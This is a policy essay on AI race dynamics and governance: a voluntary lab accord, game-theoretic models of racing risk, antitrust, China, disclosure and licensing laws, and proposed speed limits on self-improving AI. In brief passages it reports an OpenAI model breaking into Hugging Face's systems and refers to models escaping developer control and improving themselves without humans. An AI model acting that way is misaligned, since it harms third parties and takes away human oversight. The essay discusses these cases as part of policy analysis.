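The accord carries no penalties and creates no legal duties, though its text allows that laws might follow. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Amodei called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, emphasised that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

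Companies will find it hard to police each other under these terms. The auditors and the board committee work for the company they examine, and the accord does not require that company to publish their findings. If Meta's auditor discovered a serious failure, Google might never hear of it. Even if Google did, the companies have not agreed on a response, so it could only complain or relax its own controls.

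The government has since added some pressure. In October its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). In early December the task force met the signatories and agreed on the first deadlines with them, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

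Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the accord's deadlines. By 31 December, each company is to form a team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have held a meeting of the board committee. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. But the deadlines make part of the accord checkable, including whether each company has hired an auditor by the end of December.

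#### Why the accord leaves the race running

The signatories made no promise about how fast they would develop AI. Gan applies his model to the accord and finds that it would not slow the race, because a company still gains as much as before by arriving a month earlier. Each of the three developers in his model would still put half its computing power into capability research.

Audits could still reduce the danger by making developers do more safety work. Gan tests this by raising every developer's safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power. Because going fast is then less dangerous, the developers raise their capability research from 50% to 75%, leaving nothing for customers. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%. If a common rule also set the developers' research at the level best for them jointly, the probability would be 4%.

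In Gan's model, an accord that persuaded every company to do five times as much safety research would produce a fall of 21 percentage points, more than the 18 points from one developer almost stopping its capability research. But the accord sets no minimum for safety research. A company could satisfy an auditor with better paperwork and monitoring without spending more on safety research, and Gan's model can't show how much good that monitoring would do.

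The companies could have added a pledge to go slower, but Gan expects such a voluntary pledge to fail. At the slow pace that would be best for all three developers together, each would gain by speeding up again, so they would need some way to detect and punish any developer that did.

They would not need to go nearly as slowly as the ideal in Gan's model, though. A common limit that delayed the end of the takeoff by no more than 12 months would reduce the probability of catastrophe to 47%, compared with 57% if only one company limited its capability research, even if that company almost stopped.

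Gan also considers what would happen if going faster didn't improve a company's chances of market leadership, as if a lottery decided the winner. Companies would then slow down without any agreement on speed, and the risk would fall to 12%. This suggests that an agreement could target the reward for winning instead of research itself. But the result depends heavily on the assumed danger. When the risk at full speed is 25%, competition for leadership explains, on average, less than half of the extra risk from racing. The rest comes from each company ignoring the danger it creates for the others.

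### How good practice spreads

Companies can also influence one another through norms, which are shared expectations about how to behave. People enforce norms by admiring those who follow them and criticising those who don't, so companies don't need to sign an agreement.

Amodei's "Race to the Top" is a theory about how a company can create such norms. He thinks a careful company can attract recruits, publish safety techniques for others to adopt, and publish risk analyses that help the public judge the industry. Customers and the press can sometimes add to the pressure on competitors. He stresses that the phrase doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI.

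#### A practice that spread

The spread of outside evaluators fits this theory well. Anthropic promised in September 2026 to embed them, and OpenAI had followed by November. All six signatories of the accord had also agreed to some kind of external audit, which Amodei counts as a step in the same direction.

The practice weakened as it spread, because the accord requires an auditor but doesn't require giving that auditor an employee's access. Recruiting may not have been the main reason it spread. OpenAI and Meta had to answer for dangerous incidents, and the White House was asking for outside checks. Amodei's stories about candidates who chose Anthropic for its practices can't show how much each of these pressures mattered.

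#### A practice that companies weakened

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks within about eight months, so the practice of having such a policy spread quickly. But all three companies later changed their policies to account for careless rivals, and Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally.

The difference in how much a company gives up probably explains much of this. A company that admits a few evaluators loses some privacy and may get better recruits. A company that pauses for six months could lose its place in the market, and attracting more idealistic applicants is unlikely to make up for that. Competition for staff and reputation can therefore spread practices that require little sacrifice, but it is much less likely to sustain one that puts a company behind its rivals.

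Amodei still hopes that Anthropic's example can help with the expensive practices. He presents the company's recent steps, including the six-week delay in pretraining, as demonstrating principles he wants the law to apply to everyone. The delay then matters more because it shows that a leading company can follow such a rule and stay in business than because of the time it gains. Competitors might also conclude that they can leave the expensive practices to Anthropic.

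### Why Google's caution created no norm

Google held back its chatbots for almost three years, but no other company seems to have felt obliged to do the same. One reason is that Google never stated a rule for others to follow, so OpenAI could release ChatGPT without breaking one. Google said that LaMDA needed more work, which is a judgement about one product.

The pressures Amodei describes also worked against Google. Its caution drove away De Freitas and Shazeer instead of attracting staff. Customers couldn't reward Google for a product they had never seen. Within days of ChatGPT's release, journalists were asking why Google had given up its lead. Google's caution also protected its advertising business, and a company earns little moral credit for restraint that appears profitable.

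Google's caution also conflicted with OpenAI's belief in gradual release. By that standard, Google fell short by keeping its chatbot private. There could be no norm against early release because the leading developers disagreed about whether it was wrong.

Anthropic's restraint in 2022 earned admiration and may have helped the company hire people worried about AI safety, but only after ChatGPT was released. Developers can't spread a norm, even one that everyone accepts, through restraint that nobody sees.

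### Antitrust law and smaller competitors

In the United States, an agreement between competitors is legally riskier than a decision by one company, because courts applying antitrust law usually rule against rivals that jointly restrict what they sell. If Google and OpenAI had agreed in 2022 to keep their chatbots off the market, the agreement might have looked like an attempt to protect Google's search monopoly. The Justice Department later used Google's delay against it even though Google had acted alone.

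Askell and colleagues distinguish competition that benefits the public from competition that harms it. Companies in a price war would all earn more if they stopped, but the public benefits from the lower prices. Companies that compete by polluting, however, hurt people who never bought their products. A race that makes AI less safe resembles pollution. Companies can agree on a minimum of safety while continuing to compete on research.

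Gan points to American guidance under which authorities judge qualifying joint research and standard-setting by a "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits against the damage to competition instead of treating it as automatically illegal. An agreement on audits should be fairly easy to defend under this rule. An agreement to slow research would be harder to defend, because customers would wait longer for better products. Sharing the profits of market leadership would reduce the incentive to race, but it would look very much like a cartel. Even the signatories' plan to meet regularly about standards may raise antitrust concerns, according to a law firm that Gan cites.

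A related worry is that the largest companies will write safety rules that protect them from competition. Chen argues that Amodei's call to slow down let the leading laboratories present themselves as the obvious choice to write such rules, while smaller companies would struggle to afford compliance. According to Chen, 26 state attorneys general have urged Congress to legislate on AI safety without shielding the leading companies from competition.

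The cost can fall unevenly. A $5 million audit would take a quarter of the revenue of a company that earns $20 million, but 0.05% of the revenue of one that earns $10 billion. An agreement can avoid much of this by applying only to companies that train the most advanced models, since these already spend enormous sums. The accord is limited to such companies and is voluntary, so it gives its signatories no legal power to keep anyone out. A joint limit on speed deserves more suspicion because it could keep the leading companies ahead. It would be easier to trust if those companies gave up the most and outsiders could check that they were using the time for safety.

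### Developers outside the agreement

Microsoft, Amazon and others did not sign the accord, nor did any Chinese company. An agreement can still reduce the risk of accidents at the companies that sign it, but a single developer outside the agreement can undo its protection against criminals by releasing an unguarded model.

Outsiders also limit how long the signatories can go slowly without losing the lead. Suppose the signatories are seven months ahead and stop completely. An outsider that continues at full speed will catch up in seven months. If they go at half speed instead, the outsider will need 14 months, but they will do seven months' worth of work in that time, so they will still have delayed their own progress by only seven months. Whatever pace they choose, their total delay before the outsider catches up equals their initial lead.

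The signatories can gain more time if the outsider slows down too. If it manages only 80% of full speed while they go at half speed, it takes about 23 months to catch up, and the signatories' delay grows to nearly 12 months. The outsider could slow down because it copies the leaders' work and has less to copy, or because it can't buy enough chips. This is one reason someone who wants American companies to slow down might also want to restrict chip exports to China, as Amodei does.

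### China and the dispute over a pause

Amodei rejects a full stop or pause as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible.

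Lifland and the AI Futures Project disagree with him mainly about how much time safety requires. They think making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter, so they conclude that a slowdown within the United States is probably not enough. For example, if safety needed five extra years, a seven-month lead would provide about an eighth of that time.

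They therefore recommend that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, use the pause to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume, but only as fast as necessary to avoid losing to China. They would meanwhile look for ways to slow China down.

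This is a bet that American restraint would make China more willing to agree. It might, if Chinese leaders also fear losing control of AI and have been racing mainly because they expect the United States to race. It might not, because a country that is behind has good reason to use a rival's pause to catch up and then negotiate from a stronger position. Catching up would not necessarily show bad faith, since the follower in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy stops only once it has caught up. But American leaders would lose their advantage before they learned whether China would stop.

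Amodei's plan risks less of that advantage, but it gives China less reason to cooperate. Export controls preserve the American lead by denying China chips, which is almost the opposite of Stafford and Trager's offer to share discoveries with a competitor that holds back. The United States could try to combine the two, for instance by offering China access to AI's medical and scientific benefits while keeping the controls until inspectors confirmed that it was complying. Each side would need the same information about the other's most advanced work, and both have strong military reasons to hide it.

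The US and Chinese governments have had some contact, and Amodei welcomes the White House's steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help the two countries contain an accident, and regular use might build some trust, but it doesn't commit either country to slow down. Members of the public who want such a commitment now have an organised campaign, Team Human, which *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as a movement for an international agreement to slow AI down.

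## Laws and government control of releases

A law can bind the developer least inclined to wait, which neither one company's restraint nor a voluntary agreement can do. In the earlier example of four cautious developers and a careless one, stopping the careless one raised the chance of no dangerous release from 24% to 81%. Amodei wants legislation for a similar reason. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes his warning that "the defection of one company" is enough to endanger the public, even if most of the others are careful.

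Laws can constrain AI developers in four ways. A disclosure duty makes a company reveal its tests and precautions, but the company still decides whether to release a model. An approval rule gives that decision to someone else. Liability leaves the decision with the company but makes it pay for any harm that follows. A speed limit restricts how fast a company may make its models more capable, whether or not it plans to release them.

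### Disclosure duties

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that use more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model. They must publish a report on each new model of that size when they release it. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk.

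The law defines that risk narrowly. A single incident has to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model also has to contribute in one of a few listed ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The July text of a federal bill, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), uses the same thresholds.

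In 2024, California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state bills then shifted from liability towards transparency, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047. New York and Illinois have since passed laws like California's, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

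Anthropic supported all three state laws. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 the company could foresee serious dangers but not the form they would take. Detailed rules might have produced useless paperwork and missed the real risks, so he wanted disclosure first, to gather evidence for better rules later.

Disclosure can also make restraint easier for rivals to believe. Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own published framework, including any release condition in it, risks a penalty of up to $1 million. But that amount is trivial for such a company, which can also rewrite the framework as long as it publishes its reasons.

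The European Union's AI Act goes further. Since August 2025, it has required anyone who offers a new general-purpose model in the EU to document it, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must also test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Developers don't need permission to release a model, but the Act gives the European Commission power from August 2026 to fine them up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to have a model withdrawn.

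### How a voluntary framework came to resemble licensing

The US government began controlling releases in June 2026 without a new law. On 2 June, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It instructs agencies to design a "voluntary framework" for the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, using classified tests of hacking ability. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model. A draft from May allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

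The order expressly does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement unless a statute allowed it, and that courts would quickly have blocked the attempt.

Ten days later, the administration used an existing statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, against a single company, Anthropic. On 9 June, Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with cybersecurity safeguards. The government had tested the model and approved its release, according to a person close to the company cited by the Miami Herald. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter under the act. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the company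 now needed a licence to give any foreign person, even an employee, access to its Mythos and Fable models. The law firm calls the step unprecedented. Anthropic then withdrew the models for all users.

On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. He wrote in his letter that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that he lifted the remaining controls four days later, after Anthropic added safeguards, and that the company said access would return on 1 July. The public had gone without Fable 5 for 19 days.

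By then the government had also asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. OpenAI complied, releasing it on 26 June only to partners whose names it had shared with officials, and received clearance for a broad launch by 8 July. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, concluded from OpenAI's wait that the administration was not singling out Anthropic, which had been unclear until then. OpenAI said it didn't think such a process should become the long-term default, according to the risk-analysis firm RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI had publicly called for licensing of powerful models three years earlier.

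#### Whether this amounts to licensing

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the fullest argument that such a system exists. The liberal think tank argues that the administration's steps together let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, though no single step created a licensing regime. After what happened to Anthropic, a company that receives a "voluntary" request has good reason to think it will suffer for refusing. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion in June.

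The argument is convincing about the effect. Within a month, two leading developers kept finished models from the public because the government wanted them to. But a normal licensing system has published criteria, deadlines and a way to appeal. The administration reportedly finished its framework in August and refused to publish it. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered.

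This secrecy makes the system a poor substitute for a common rule. A developer that can't read the rule can't be sure its competitors face the same one, so it has little reason to slow down in the belief that they will too. It may also suspect favouritism. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the action against Anthropic had more to do with a long dispute over military use of Claude than with danger from the model. The Center for American Progress, which also mentions the dispute, accepts that the action may have been legitimate.

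### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious bills on frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, making the administration's current practice law. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Both rely on independent organisations to examine the models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside the companies and require testing before even internal use of a model. It would also set safety standards and let the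 commerce secretary stop a release.

None of the three would override stronger state laws, which is a recent change. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft in September would have both let the federal government block models and overridden state rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that the July version of the FRONTIER Act would override state laws on catastrophic risk immediately, while the private audit system meant to replace them would take years to build. The group also complained that this version let developers decide whether to release a dangerous model.

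Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January, but President Trump can veto the bills they pass. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects a veto and thinks a bipartisan approach is unlikely. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks some Republicans have seen the consequences of inaction and may cooperate.

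### Liability for harm

Liability could remove one of the main reasons companies abandon restraint. In the earlier example, a chatbot would earn $100 million a month and do $150 million in harm. Releasing it became worthwhile once a rival had launched, because waiting no longer prevented most of that harm. If every company had to pay for all the harm its own chatbot caused, a company with 60% of the expected use would earn $60 million and owe $90 million, so it would do better to wait even after a rival's launch. The rival would face a similar bill and might never have launched.

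In practice, plaintiffs recover much less in court. In 2023 ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the American radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI, and a Georgia court ruled for the company two years later, partly because OpenAI had warned users about such errors.

In a catastrophe, liability is also limited by how much the company can pay. A 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage amounts to $10 billion in expected damage, but a company worth $100 billion can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is $1 billion.

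The SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. One example is a model breaking into another company's systems, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. Amodei's position, quoted in the blogger Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), is more conventional. He wants companies to be liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation, but he doesn't think liability alone is enough, and Mowshowitz agrees. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on one proposed framework, calls liability the hardest part to define, because the proposal states it as a single principle without a workable standard.

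### Limits on speed

In June 2026, Amodei wanted AI regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which tests aircraft designs and can ground unsafe planes. Qualified outsiders would test large models for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and the government could block a model's deployment on those grounds. He thought stricter measures might become necessary but didn't want to go further than the evidence supported.

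By the end of November he wanted more. The legislation he now proposes has five principles:

- Companies assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or start using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed organisations test every frontier model, and the government can block its training and internal use as well as its release.
- Embedded evaluators get roughly the access that employees have.
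- A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement.
- The law moderates how fast AI capabilities advance across the whole industry.

The speed limit could be a waiting period before a company uses a much more capable model to help build the next one. According to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's experiment uses 14 days. If the delay to AI progress grew in proportion to the wait, Lifland's estimate for the 14-day version suggests that the legal version would postpone the full automation of AI research by two to three months. That is still short, but the law would bind every American developer, so none would fall behind the others by complying.

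No American law yet limits how fast companies develop AI. The SAFE AI Act would come closest, since it would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) limit the growth of capabilities or the resources companies use to develop models. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. A more modest bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have CAISI track how far AI systems are building their successors so that the government stays informed, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

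### November 2022 under these rules

Most of the rules above would not have covered ChatGPT, because it was a modest update of a model family that OpenAI already sold to developers, and nobody had found that it could help cause a catastrophe.

| Rule | Would it have covered ChatGPT? | Probable effect on the race |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No, too little computing power | None |
| EU duties for all general-purpose models | Yes | Some paperwork, little delay |
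| EU duties for systemic risk | No, but they would have covered GPT-4 | More safety work around GPT-4's release |
| 2026 executive order | No, too little hacking ability | None |
| Approval for every leading model, with a 30-day review | Possibly | ChatGPT two weeks later |
| Ordinary liability law | Yes, and it already applied | Lawsuits after the race had begun |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days before AI helps build AI | No | None |

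The computing thresholds are far above what it took to train the chatbots of 2022. Epoch AI's rough estimate for GPT-3.5, the kind of model behind ChatGPT, is 2.6 × 10^24 operations, about a quarter of the European threshold for systemic risk and a fortieth of the threshold in California's SB 53. LaMDA took even less. Even GPT-4, at about 2 × 10^25, would have fallen below the California threshold.

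Lowering the thresholds would have created a different problem, because SB 53's framework duty starts at $500 million in revenue. It would have applied to Google but not to OpenAI, whose 2022 revenue was reportedly about $30 million. An early federal draft, the Great American AI Act, exempted companies with revenue below $50 million altogether, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Such exemptions are meant to protect small companies that pose little danger, but in 2022 they would have left OpenAI, which started the race, free to launch while adding requirements for Google, which had waited.

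#### A review before launch

An approval rule might have applied to ChatGPT if it covered any model as capable as the best then available. But developers could already use GPT-3.5 models in their own programs, so a regulator might have reviewed the technology months before ChatGPT's release. ChatGPT's main new features were its conversational training and a free public web page. Tests for dangerous abilities aren't designed to predict sudden demand from millions of people.

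If the rule had applied anyway, OpenAI would have had to wait. Its officials reportedly decided in mid-November to launch within two weeks, so a 30-day review would have moved the launch to mid-December, and the 90-day review in Trump's May draft would have moved it to mid-February. Examiners checking whether the chatbot could help with weapons or hacking would probably have found nothing serious and approved it. A 30-day review would hardly have affected Google, because it took 43 days to open Bard to the public after announcing it.

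A public register of applications could have mattered more than the 30-day wait itself. OpenAI reportedly hurried because it feared that Anthropic was about to release a chatbot. With a register, OpenAI could have checked whether Anthropic had applied. If it had not, OpenAI would have known that Anthropic could not launch for at least 30 days, which would have removed the reported reason for the rush. However, companies might start applying early for everything, which would make the register much less informative.

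European privacy regulators intervened against both ChatGPT and Bard in 2023, with little effect on the race. Italy's regulator made OpenAI suspend ChatGPT there for about four weeks in April, when it already had a huge number of users. In June, Ireland's regulator said Google had not given it enough information about Bard, and Google postponed the EU launch until July. If anything, the interventions favoured OpenAI, which had released its chatbot first, because its suspension covered one country while Google's delay kept Bard out of most of Europe.

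#### A rule that would have changed more

A cap on computing power would have had a larger effect, perhaps delaying GPT-4, a much more capable model than ChatGPT, by a year. GPT-4 used about 65 times as much computing power in training as GPT-3 and finished training just over two years later. If the law had let training runs grow no more than fourfold a year, OpenAI would have needed three years to reach that size. ChatGPT would still have come out on schedule, because GPT-3.5, the model behind it, used only about eight times as much computing power as GPT-3 and would have fitted under the cap.

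Legislators could instead have required chatbots to meet a standard for truthfulness and toxicity. ChatGPT and LaMDA would probably both have failed. Such a rule would have rewarded Google's caution by making other developers wait too. It would also have protected Google's search business from the first product in years to threaten it, and kept a useful tool from the public because of mistakes that people mostly learned to tolerate.

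The chatbot race is a weak argument for laws against catastrophic AI. Such laws probably wouldn't have stopped it from starting, and a law broad enough to do so would have had to be justified by ordinary harm to consumers. Amodei concedes that AI resembled the latest consumer app to anyone who looked only at what it could do in those years. Google's reversal does show that a company may abandon its caution after a competitor's launch, which matters more when the technology can do more harm. Claude Mythos Preview is better evidence for approval rules, because officials could test its danger before its public release.

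### The price of government control

Legislatures are slow, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only 18 months after it passed. At the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, models could by then reliably complete cyber tasks about 14 times as long as when the act passed. A regulator also needs enough staff to examine every model, and the Institute for Security and Technology warns that a release gate constrains developers only in proportion to CAISI's capacity. It adds that because there are only about five leading American developers, the government could do the assessments itself, perhaps faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors.

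Governments can act quickly when they already have the power, as the Commerce Department did three days after Fable 5's launch. The SAFE AI Act would let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. But a power that officials can use this quickly is also easier to abuse. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that an administration that can block a company's revenue can extract concessions, including control over what a model may say. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration secretly giving its own party early access to a new model before an election.

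Both dangers are reasons to limit the power, and the proposals include some limits. Amodei would restrict it to a few named risks and require a well-defined procedure. The Center for American Progress wants mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. But these protections take time. A company that wins its case after six months may find that competitors have caught up with the model it was defending. Regulators can also come to depend on the companies they oversee for technical knowledge, so Cohen wants AI expertise that AI companies don't own.

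Laws, like safety agreements, could also entrench large companies. Legislators usually respond with exemptions, but startups dispute that these spare them the burden, according to Lawfare. The events of 2022 raise the opposite worry, that an exemption can free the company that sets the pace. The July version of the FRONTIER Act tied its coverage to large research spending, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Research spending is a better test than revenue for a company like OpenAI in 2022, which spent far more than it earned.

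Delay also harms people who would have used the model, sometimes including people the model would have protected. Axios reported that allied countries lost a tool they were using for cyber defence when Anthropic withdrew Mythos 5. Letting approved organisations keep access during a review would avoid much of that loss. A short review can also become a long one. Amodei complains that new drugs typically take seven to eight years to pass through regulators, and he wants that process sped up even as he asks for more scrutiny of AI.

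The most common objection is that American rules would help China. RANE warns that the June restrictions could slow innovation and let Chinese companies win customers abroad. Amodei replies that the United States can adopt careful rules without giving China an advantage if it also blocks exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, stops Chinese companies from renting American data centres, protects model weights and cracks down on distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. These measures would not stop a criminal from downloading an open-weight model that a Chinese company has already released.

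How much of the lead the rules would use up depends on their design. A 30-day review makes each release a month late, but the delays don't add up because research continues during the review. They would add up if developers had to wait 60 to 90 days before using each new model to help build the next. With two new models a year, developers would lose at most four to six months of progress annually, which could use up a seven-month lead in 14 to 21 months. The actual loss would be smaller because human researchers and older models would keep working during each wait.
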